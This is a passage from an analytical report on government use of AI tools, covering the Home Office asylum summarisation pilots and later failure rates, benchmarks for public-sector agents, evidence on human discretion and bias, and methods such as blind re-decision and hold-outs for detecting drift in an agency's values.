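The British Home Office has used a language model to help officials with asylum decisions, where the stakes are much higher. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and its Asylum Policy Search tool answers officials' questions about conditions in other countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) describes pilots of both tools.

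Officials used the summaries in two eight-week phases in 2024. The first phase had 60 people and the second had 45, with a comparison group of 15 each time. The summaries cut the average time spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The policy tool, which the department tested between October and December, saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checkers approved a similar proportion of decisions with and without the tools. None of the officials interviewed about the summaries thought these had influenced their decisions.

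That is only somewhat reassuring. Specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested only decisions made with the better summaries. People are also bad at recognizing what influenced them, as the writing experiments showed. And the pilot was small, logging 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If about half of all claims succeed, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 percentage points between groups of that size. The pilot could not have detected a real shift of two points, which would affect about 350 people among the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles each month.

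The comparison group did not set a high standard either. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Britain's borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), found that managers had focused on productivity with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. If officials relied more on summaries under that pressure, the tool would have reinforced an existing priority on productivity.

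The summary tool became operational for asylum caseworkers in late April 2026. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the blogger and academic Illingworth (2026) sees a contradiction, because the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only as far as the summary replaces that review. This goes a little too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read the full record faster without skipping anything, and officials in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But the summary may also lead officials to look for what it mentions and pass quickly over the rest.

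After the rollout, the department's specialists no longer checked every summary. Between April and July they checked 203, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, and 45 (22%) failed. They gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 (54%) failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* compares these rates with the pilot's 9%, but notes that it was unclear how the checkers decided that a summary had failed, so the tool may not have become worse.

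The marking scheme is more revealing than the failure rate. According to a Home Office freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or scores badly on consistency. The checkers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail. Suppose a woman spends most of her interview describing threats from the police and mentions once that her brother was killed. A summary that left out the killing, the fact that decides her claim, could still pass if it was consistent with the transcript and useful for orientation.

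The claimant would be the person most likely to notice an omission, but she doesn't see the summary, and the department does not specifically tell claimants that it used AI. The official would also have difficulty, because the designers kept the pilot version simple by leaving out references to the transcript. Suppose 8 of every 100 summaries lack a decisive fact, and officials discover the omission only when they read the whole transcript carefully. The omissions harm nobody if officials do that in every case, but if they do it in only three-quarters of cases, two people get a decision made without their strongest evidence.

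Open Rights Group, the campaign group that obtained many of these figures, wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the policy tool's text is not checked for quality and that the department has refused to publish the instructions it gives the summary model. According to a legal opinion the group commissioned, denying applicants the chance to correct an inaccurate summary may breach data protection law. In a response quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information.

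There is no sign yet that the summaries have made asylum decisions harsher or more lenient, but the evidence covers too short a time to settle the question. The two pilot phases lasted eight weeks each, and the later sampling covered about three months. Rickman ran models on stored records, as did Moon and colleagues, without officials using the results. The change that Bate and Lloyd describe would take many months or years to develop, so none of these studies could have detected it.

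### Unrecorded advice, shared models and updates

A risk score usually leaves a number in the file, but an official who pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks whether the hardship sounds genuine may leave no record of doing so. In *Value-Centric AI*, Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) warn that machine-generated advice can influence decisions without anyone recording it as a source, sometimes through tools the organisation never authorised, and that users may not realise how much they relied on it. In the debt case, the file would contain only the letter and the refusal. An auditor could see that refusals had risen but could not tell which cases involved a chatbot's advice.

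Their article is an editorial and doesn't estimate how common this is. An agency can also reduce the problem. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems don't necessarily keep the records needed for accountability, but they argue that gaps in responsibility result from design decisions. An approved tool could save the question, the answer and the model version with each case. It wouldn't record what staff do on their own phones, but staff have less reason to use another tool if the approved one works well.

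Summaries that do reach the file can cause a different problem, because later summaries may build on them. Suppose a care record has 100 relevant facts, and each yearly review works only from the previous summary and omits a tenth of its facts. After five reviews, about 59 facts remain (100 × 0.9⁵). If the summaries omit women's health problems more often than men's, later officials will find records that seem to confirm that the women needed less help.

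Many agencies may also depend on the same few models. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that an institution benefits from having officials with different temperaments, since one may question what another takes for granted. Suppose two out of ten officials tend to overlook informal rent. Their colleagues grant waivers in similar cases, so an applicant's adviser can point to the difference. If all ten start from summaries that leave out informal rent, that difference may disappear. Other agencies that use the same model could have the same gap, in which case comparing their decisions would not reveal it. Some of the variety would remain if officials rewrote the summaries or read the originals.

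An update by the supplier can then change the text in all these places at once. When Colorado's programmers entered a wrong rule, the error affected one state and was listed in that state's release notes. An agency that rents a language model can keep its instructions the same and still get summaries with a different emphasis after the supplier replaces the model. In the gender study, Gemma and Llama 3 summarised the same records. The two models came out in the same year, but a council that switched from one to the other would have changed how its files described women.

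Keeping an old version of a model prevents sudden changes but also preserves its faults. According to Open Rights Group, both asylum tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, though the Home Office has publicly referred only to "a Large Language Model". A supplier can also withdraw a version. Schmitz and Bryson warn more generally that a government may depend heavily on a product that matters little to its provider, which could lose interest in it or go bankrupt.

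### Agents that carry a case through several steps

An agent combines all of these roles. In the debt case, it might search the woman's records, find no bank statement, either accept her letter as enough or send a reminder, look up the hardship rule, and draft a refusal. An official who reviews only the draft would not see that the agent had stopped searching after the second database.

Agencies often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, to judge whether an agent is fit for such work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) drew on public administration research to derive criteria for a useful benchmark. Its tasks should be realistic, of a kind that public bodies do, and linked so that the result of one step feeds into the next. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether the agent treats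 different groups fairly.

None of the more than 1,300 papers examined met all the criteria. Only 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and a single paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested linked tasks specific to the public sector, covering court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. None covered benefits decisions or child protection.

The gaps matter because an agent can score well on separate tasks and still do poorly on whole cases. If it gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated, it gets the whole case right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An average also doesn't show whose cases the agent gets wrong. An agent that handles 90% of cases correctly might get 95% right for the four-fifths of applicants who have a lease and 70% right for the fifth who don't.

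The percentages are uncertain because a language model did most of the classifying. Its labels matched human readers' labels poorly on which benchmarks tested linked tasks, and it counted more of them than the humans did, so the true number may be lower. It labeled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the humans did, so it may have missed some. The search also covered only published research. An agency or supplier may have better tests of its own, but unless it publishes them, an applicant cannot find out whether anyone checked how the agent treats people without a lease.

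## When is less discretion an improvement?

An applicant without a lease might do badly with an AI agent, but her chances with a human official can depend on who opens her file. Officials who apply the same law to similar cases often reach very different results, and prejudice explains some of the differences. Software could reduce both the inconsistency and the prejudice.

### How much depends on the official

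American immigration courts are an extreme example. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, one judge in San Francisco denied 1.3% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%, according to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses government records. The courts say they assign cases at random, so judges in the same court who each decide at least 100 claims should see a similar mix of strong and weak ones. If so, a gap this large must come mostly from the judges. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) had already found in *Refugee Roulette* that an applicant's chances varied with the judge's gender and earlier career. The gap has lasted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that San Francisco judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%.

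These figures exaggerate the usual difference, because they compare the two most extreme of about 50 judges, and some judges handle specialised cases. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) makes a fairer comparison of judges who hear disability benefit appeals. After allowing for differences between claimants, hearing offices and other factors, GAO estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could differ by 46 percentage points between a judge near the strict end of the range and one near the generous end.

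A program that always gives the same answer to the same data would remove the luck of which official handles a request, but it would also make the choice of rule matter more. Suppose 100 people in identical hardship ask for waivers. Half go to an official who grants 80% of requests and half to one who grants 20%, so 50 people get waivers. A program that treats them all alike must grant either 100 waivers or none. If these people should get waivers, the right rule helps 50 more of them than the two officials did, and the wrong rule helps 50 fewer.

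Agencies can also make officials more consistent without automating their decisions. The gap between disability judges narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, a small gain for eight years, which officials credited to training and quality checks. Schoenholtz and colleagues likewise recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but did not recommend quotas. TRAC found that an earlier effort to reduce disparities between immigration judges worked while it lasted, but that such gains can fade when attention shifts.

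### When discretion carries prejudice

Zouridis and colleagues report that officials at the early Dutch student grants office followed an informal code of giving women less because they could sew their own clothes. The Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative cases until after the 1980s, and few outsiders checked the officials' work, so a woman who objected had little chance of getting the practice overturned.

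To code the same deduction, a programmer would have had to write a line of code that reduced women's payments, and a lawyer or member of parliament could have found that line. A model trained on the office's past decisions could learn to pay women less without anyone writing such a line.

More recently, Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues studied 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose phones recorded how fast they drove. Beckwith summarises the study in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The two groups did not differ significantly in accidents or repeat offences, so more dangerous driving is unlikely to explain the gap. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago suggests that speed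 cameras could reduce such selective enforcement. This would work only if the authorities did not concentrate the cameras in minority neighbourhoods.

Automation also reduced a racial gap in American pandemic loans. The government fully guaranteed these small-business loans and fixed their size as a share of payroll, but private lenders chose whom to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied small banks that began processing applications automatically. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that did not automate. Part of the rise occurred because automated lenders could make smaller loans and reach more places. But the effect was still 4.3 points after controlling for loan size, location and other features of the firms, and it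 was larger in areas with more racial animus.

A loan marketplace provided a further check, because it sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random. Conventional lenders were 12% less likely to fund a Black-owned firm than a similar firm whose owner was not Black. Highly automated online lenders showed no such gap.

In both the speeding and loan cases, the law had already settled what should matter, and a machine could measure it, whether it was a driver's speed or a firm's payroll. The lenders also bore no credit risk that might have called for judgment. Discretion therefore added little except room for bias. Automating decisions about hardship may not bring the same benefits, because the important facts may not be in any database.

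### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool for a decision that needs more judgment. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, they could see the tool's risk score only for randomly chosen families. The tool was similar to the one in Douglas County, so its score did not reflect the new allegation. The teams could ignore the score.

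The researchers followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Where the score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified the index in advance. They detected no change in the number of new reports or removals from home.

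The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and did not investigate high-scoring families more often, so they did not achieve this by obeying the score. But the children they chose not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. They also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. One plausible explanation is that the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation.

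The results on fairness are less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were comparable, but the trial included only 170 Black children. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

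They also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have done no better than they did with social workers who could see the score. The county would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers did without the tool. The trial therefore supports giving officials better information, but not taking the decision away from them.

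### What officials can catch

A common argument for discretion, supported by strong evidence, is that no rule can foresee every hardship. Peru's criteria missed street traders who had lost their income within weeks, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a law without a hardship clause helped ruin families over small unpaid sums. An official with the power to make exceptions could have helped in both places, though officials may not use that power.

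Officials can also notice a tool's errors, as staff at the American child abuse hotline did with faulty scores. But noticing an error is only useful if someone fixes it. In Colorado, caseworkers had to work around errors that the state was slow to correct.

Officials might refuse an unlawful instruction. A minister who wants caseworkers to break the law needs hundreds of people to cooperate, any of whom could object, delay or tell a journalist, while automating the same unlawful step may take only a few developers. This is a good reason to be wary of full automation, but there is little evidence that officials actually refuse. When Australia tried an early version of Robodebt by hand in 2015, staff carried out the unlawful step themselves.

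A government can also replace officials who stand in its way. In June 2026, American immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of the number serving at the end of 2024. Judges who stayed also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided cases from 2021 through 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

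TRAC's figures show that outcomes can change dramatically while people still make every decision. Discretion protects applicants from a government only if officials can disagree with it without losing their jobs. The figures don't show that anyone gave the judges an unlawful instruction. The grant rate had been falling since the previous administration, and changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain part of the decline.

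### Four tests for a change in values

An agency should not keep every value it once had. Few people would want the sewing rule back just because it came first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some shifts in values are improvements, and that a record of preferences cannot show which ones. If a society accepts slavery and later rejects it, the record shows that its preferences changed but not why.

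Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be better than an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it. The sewing rule had such a flaw. It was apparently meant to match grants to needs, but it used a stereotype to judge those needs. Edelman and colleagues also distinguish changes that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

Their proposal is still mostly theoretical, and people will disagree about what counts as an error. One minister might call generous waivers a mistake that the agency has finally corrected, while another might say the same about strict ones. The ministers could still agree on how to test such a change without agreeing on the outcome. Four reasonable tests are whether someone with authority knowingly decided on the change, whether the public can see it, whether the people affected can challenge it,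 and whether the agency can reverse it.

The table applies these tests to Robodebt's income averaging and to Dutch child benefit, where a computer changes the payment when a child turns 6 or 12.

| Test | Dutch child benefit | Robodebt's averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by someone with authority | Yes. The law sets the ages | No. Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| Visible | Mostly. The law is public, but parents get a written decision only if they ask | No. The online form did not warn people that the system would average their income |
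| Open to challenge | Yes. Parents can appeal to an independent judge | Barely. People had to disprove debts from years earlier |
| Reversible | Yes. Parliament can change the ages, and the computer can recalculate payments | Only partly. The government cancelled debts and paid compensation, but years later |

Child benefit passes, but a parent who never receives a decision may not realise there is something to appeal. The agency could improve the system by sending a short notice.

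Some changes pass only some of the tests. ICE's managers had the authority to stop their tool from recommending release, and they could easily have restored the option, but they made the change out of public view. Only the first test identifies drift, while the other three help show whether a change should be kept, regardless of who made it.

A cruel policy could still pass all four tests if parliament adopted it openly, allowed appeals and kept the power to repeal it. An improvement could also fail them if officials made it quietly, as when they abandon the sewing rule without announcing it. In that case, the agency should adopt the better practice openly rather than return to the old one.

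### Tools that keep old values in place

A tool can also stop an agency's values from changing when they should. If the Dutch grants office had trained a model on its early decisions, the model could have kept proposing smaller grants for women after officials stopped believing in the sewing rule. This is value lock-in, which Cordella and Gualdi saw in Peru's household targeting system.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulated how this might happen with personal AI assistants. The simulation had 1,000 users, each paired with an assistant. Each user's values were a point in a 60-dimensional space, and a second point, which moved over time, represented the values best suited to current conditions. Users learned from experience and moved towards that second point, but they also copied their neighbours and changed a little at random. Each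 assistant built a model of its user's values from the past and pulled the user back towards that model.

For a single pair, leaving out neighbours and random changes, the researchers derived how far the user eventually falls behind:

**lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)**

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its model of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. The lag is the number of time steps by which the user trails behind current conditions. With w at the simulation's usual value of 0.05, the formula gives these results:

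| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

When an assistant pulls strongly on its user but updates slowly, the user falls far behind. Faster updating removes much of the problem. In the simulations, users with strong but slow assistants also took much longer to recover from sudden changes. Users may not notice the problem. In the second and third rows, the assistant trails its user by the same 10 steps, so it seems equally in tune with the user in both.

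The result that a stronger pull is worse follows largely from the assumptions. In the simulation, each group always has a best set of values, users move towards it by themselves, and the assistant can only hold them back. Tomašev and colleagues also did not model institutions, which can change direction by passing a law or issuing an instruction. If parliament redefined hardship, a programmer could rewrite a hand-coded rule within days. A model trained on past waivers would be harder to correct, because it would have no decisions under the new definition to learn from.

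Frequent retraining would reduce the lag, but it could also spread drift, because the tool would learn from overworked officials' latest refusals. A tool trained on older, more generous decisions would at least keep proposing waivers that the officials had stopped granting.

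## How can an institution measure whether its values have moved?

Suppose the benefits agency gives its officials a tool that recommends whether to grant each hardship waiver, and a year later they are granting fewer. Perhaps fewer applicants were in real hardship that year, or a minister asked for stricter decisions. Or officials may now be refusing people they would once have helped, although nobody decided that they should. The agency can tell these explanations apart only if it starts collecting evidence before it introduces the tool.

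### Five steps, starting before the tool

1. Name the values at stake and the decisions that show them. Busch and Henriksen discuss ethical, democratic, professional and relational values, which makes a useful checklist. For waivers, compassion shows in how many people in hardship get one, and equal treatment in whether people without a lease do as well as people with one. Willingness to listen shows in how many applicants officials phone before refusing.
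2. Record a baseline before anyone uses the tool, even in a pilot. The agency keeps a random sample of a year's files and decisions, surveys its staff, and asks officials and reviewers to decide a set of test cases. It also notes the rules, quotas and staffing at the time.
3. Choose at least two measures with different weaknesses.
4. Write down how large a change will trigger a review, and who will receive the results, before anyone has seen them.
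5. Repeat the measurements at fixed intervals, and after any change to the tool, its instructions or the daily quota. With a rented language model, this includes the supplier's updates.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-decision | Officials treating similar cases differently from before | Anything missing from the file, and changes in the reviewers' own standards |
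| Hold-out | The tool's immediate effect on decisions | Habits that officials carry into cases without the tool |
| Override rates by direction | Where officials and the tool disagree | The reasons, and disagreements officials don't act on |
| Appeals and complaints | Harm that people notice and contest | People who accept a wrong decision |
| Repeated staff surveys | Changes in how officials describe their approach | Changes they haven't noticed or won't admit |
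| Observation of work | Skipped documents, shortcuts and workarounds | Rare events, and what people do when nobody is watching |

### Deciding old cases again

In a blind re-decision, reviewers decide old cases again without seeing the date, the tool's advice or the original outcome. Suppose the agency randomly draws 400 debt-waiver requests from the year before it adopted the tool and 400 from the year after, then shuffles them together. If the reviewers waive 120 debts in each set, that suggests the cases were similar in both years.

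| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the reviewers would waive | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, the office waived | 84 (70%) | 54 (45%) |
| Of these, the office refused (wrongful refusals) | 36 | 66 |
| Cases the reviewers would refuse | 280 | 280 |
| Of these, the office waived (wrongful waivers) | 24 | 18 |
| Wrongful refusals per wrongful waiver | 1.5 | 3.7 |

"Wrongful" here means only that the reviewers disagreed, since the law may allow either outcome.

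If officials had simply become careless, both kinds of error would probably have risen. Instead, wrongful refusals rose and wrongful waivers fell, which is what happens when officials start to demand stronger proof of hardship. The threshold behind the implied trade-off has probably moved. (The ratio of errors is not the implied trade-off itself, because it also depends on how many cases of each kind arrive and how hard they are to judge.)

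The agency also has to allow for chance. The standard error of the fall from 70% to 45% is

**√(0.70 × 0.30 / 120 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 120) ≈ 0.062**

or 6.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 25-point fall, so it runs from about 13 to 37 points, and chance is a poor explanation. The fall in wrongful waivers from 24 to 18, however, could easily be chance. The agency can therefore be fairly sure that officials refuse more people in hardship, but less sure how much of this comes from stricter standards and how much from poorer judgment.

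A single accuracy figure could hide the change. In the example, officials agreed with the reviewers in 85% of cases before the tool and 79% after it. If they had instead made 48 wrongful refusals and 12 wrongful waivers in the second year, agreement would have stayed at 85% while the ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful waivers rose from 1.5 to 4. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, found this problem in a study of medical diagnosis, where total accuracy could not show whether people had become better at telling cases apart or had only shifted their threshold for saying yes.

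At 12 minutes a file, the 800 files would take one reviewer about 23 working days. Having two people judge each file would double that, but it would show how often reviewers disagree. Reviewers should read the original letters, because the AI summaries in the newer files would reveal that those files are newer and would influence reviewers the same way they influenced the officials. The files also leave out phone calls that nobody recorded, so some waivers that look wrongful will be cases where the official knew more than the file shows.

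### When the reviewers have changed too

Reviewers from inside the agency may have changed their values along with everyone else there. They would judge both years by their present standards, so they would still find a difference but might see it as an improvement.

In the example, the office waived 108 of the 400 debts before the tool and 72 after it. Suppose the reviewers have become as strict as the office and would now waive only 72 in each set. They might disagree with 42 of the old waivers but only 12 of the new ones. They would then conclude in their report that the office used to be too generous and has corrected itself.

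An institution can have reviewers decide a set of test cases before the tool arrives and store their answers. Suppose an agency's reviewers would waive 60 of 200 test debts. Two years later, the agency mixes the same 200 files into a larger review, and the reviewers would waive only 40. They have changed 24 answers from waive to refuse and four from refuse to waive. Random inconsistency would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

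Reviewers might remember some of the files, so the agency can split the test cases at random and use half before it adopts the tool and half afterward. However, it then needs more cases to detect the same change. Reviewers from another agency that does not use the tool would also help.

The old answers are a fixed point for comparison, but they are not necessarily right. If the reviewers' earlier answers relied on something like the sewing rule, the agency should welcome the difference.

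Officials can answer the same test cases without the tool to measure what they have absorbed from it. The agency can also run the cases through a language model before and after a supplier's update. If the update changes the model's recommendation in 20 of the 200 files, and 18 of those go from waiver to refusal, the agency finds the one-sided change before it affects any applicants. This test takes minutes, but it doesn't show how officials will respond to the changed recommendations.

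### How many cases a hold-out needs

A hold-out is a random share of cases that officials decide without the tool. Cases with and without the tool arrive at the same time, so changes in the applicants should affect both groups similarly. A Colorado county used this method when it withheld risk scores for randomly chosen families.

Small effects require many cases. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

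**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the waiver rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one.

| Waiver rate without the tool | Waiver rate with the tool | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 18% | About 330 |
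| 27% | 22% | About 1,160 |
| 27% | 25% | About 7,500 |

The groups don't have to be equal. If the agency decides only a tenth of its cases without the tool, it can detect the fall from 27% to 22% with about 680 of those cases and 6,100 decided with the tool. An agency with 1,000 requests a month would need almost seven months to collect that many. The test ought to measure compassion towards people in hardship, but waiver rates are easier to count because nobody has to review the files. Without that review, the agency can't tell whether the lost waivers were deserved.

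### Why a hold-out can miss accumulated drift

The bigger difficulty is that the same officials decide both groups of cases. Suppose they waived 27% of debts before the tool was introduced. A year later, they waive 18% in cases decided with the tool and 20% in the hold-out group, decided without it. Comparing the two groups puts the tool's effect at two percentage points, although waivers in cases decided with the tool have fallen by nine. Officials may have learned from a year of recommendations what a "normal" refusal looks like, and may now apply this to every case. The other seven points could also have causes unrelated to the tool, and the hold-out group alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

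Experiments show that people can pick up an AI tool's biases. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify tissue samples for a fictional disease with help from a biased AI system. When the help stopped, participants kept making the same errors as the system. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the exercise with 60 assisted samples followed by 25 unassisted ones. Warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up, but those who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had worked alone throughout. Because the system consistently leaned towards either false alarms or missed cases, the bias participants picked up resembles a change in which error they tolerate.

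The medical evidence is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of how often doctors detected adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study compared only the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a tool that marks possible polyps. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the tool, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The gain that remained after removal disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences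 between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase. Experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% before the tool to 27.2% after its removal. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the earlier study.

Studies of other work also disagree. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance when people lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no average harm in a test immediately after AI access ended, and people with less education kept a modest part of their gain, though such a test can't show whether it lasted. All these studies measure skill or errors, not which lawful outcomes people prioritize. They give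 the agency good reason to check whether habits carry over, but they don't estimate how large the effect would be.

Comparing offices that have the tool with offices that get it later partly avoids this problem, because staff in the second group have not used it yet. Suppose that after a newspaper campaign about benefit fraud, offices with the tool go from waiving 70% of deserving debts to 45%, while offices without it go from 70% to 60%. If the campaign affected both groups equally, the tool accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the offices with the tool would have attributed the whole fall to it.

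### What override rates can and can't reveal

Most systems can automatically record when officials override a tool's advice, so overrides are often the easiest measure to collect. Agencies should count them separately for each kind of advice. Suppose a tool recommends recovering a debt in 700 cases and waiving it in 300. Officials override 14 of the recommendations to recover (2%) and 90 of the recommendations to waive (30%). The combined rate of about 10% would not show that 90 of the 104 overrides made the outcome harsher.

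Even the separate rates have at least three possible explanations. The tool may be nearly always right about recovery and often wrong about waivers, in which case the officials are doing their job. The interface may require a written justification for rejecting a recovery but only a click for rejecting a waiver. Or the officials may have become reluctant to waive debts.

Blind reviewers can help separate these explanations by re-deciding a sample of the recoveries that officials accepted and the waivers they rejected. If the reviewers agree with the officials in both samples, the tool's errors explain the pattern. If they conclude that many of the accepted recoveries should have been waivers, the interface or the staff is the likelier cause. The agency could then make both kinds of override equally quick for a randomly chosen half of its officials. If those officials start rejecting more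 recoveries, the old interface was discouraging them from doing so. If nothing changes, their standards have probably shifted, or they no longer check the advice.

A falling override rate is ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or officials may have stopped checking its recommendations. An agency can distinguish the two by adding 50 fictional applicants with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials correct. If they correct 40 in January and 25 in December, they are checking less carefully, whether or not the tool has improved.

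Changing what a tool can recommend can also distort its override rate. When ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, it removed the advice that officers had rejected most often. This would probably have lowered the overall override rate, even though officers were releasing fewer people.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals data costs the agency nothing extra to collect, and an independent judge may decide the appeals. But people appeal only if they know a decision might be wrong and have the energy to contest it. Suppose wrongful refusals rise from 360 to 660 a year, while the share of those people who appeal falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because AI-written letters make refusals sound better reasoned. Their appeals would fall from 72 to 66, even though the agency wrongly refused 300 more people.

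The agency therefore needs to track what share of refused applicants appeal, as well as how many succeed. It can also phone a random sample of people who did not appeal, ask why, and have reviewers look at their files. Complaints can alert the agency to problems it didn't think to measure. If several people complain that nobody phoned before refusing them, the agency can count phone calls to find out whether this has become common. The number of complaints is a poor guide by itself, because it can rise after a news report and fall when the complaints form becomes harder to find.

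### Asking staff and watching them work

A repeated survey can show whether officials describe their own approach differently over time. *Street-level Enforcement Style* (de Boer, 2018) provides a ready-made survey, which de Boer and Raaphorst later used to compare Dutch inspectors with and without the INSPECT system. Staff rate 13 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Five measure how strictly they apply rules (the legal style), four how helpful they are (facilitation) and four how far they consider other people's opinions (accommodation).

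De Boer began with 25 statements, had 11 managers and inspectors check them, and tested them on 507 inspectors. She used half the answers to find which statements belonged together and the other half to confirm the result. Words such as "clients" and "policy X" are placeholders, so the benefits agency could substitute "applicants" and "the hardship rule". It would still have to test the new version, because the statements concern face-to-face visits and many benefits officials see only files.

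The inspectorate's results show both the value of repeating a survey and how easy it is to misread one.

| Average score | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8.01 | 7.81 |
| Facilitation | 7.36 | 7.80 |
| Accommodation | 6.08 | 6.08 |

The rise in facilitation is too large for sampling error alone to explain. But the two surveys did not track the same individuals, so the rise may have occurred because inspectors changed their approach or because different inspectors answered.

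By a rough calculation from the published figures, inspectors who used INSPECT in 2018 averaged about 8.1 on legal style and the others just under 7.8. If both groups had started at the 2016 average, about two-thirds of this gap would come from the other inspectors scoring lower on legal style and the rest from INSPECT users scoring higher. Nobody knows whether they did, because INSPECT did not exist in 2016 and each person's answers were not linked between surveys. An agency can avoid this uncertainty by giving each employee an anonymous code that stays the same from one survey to the next.

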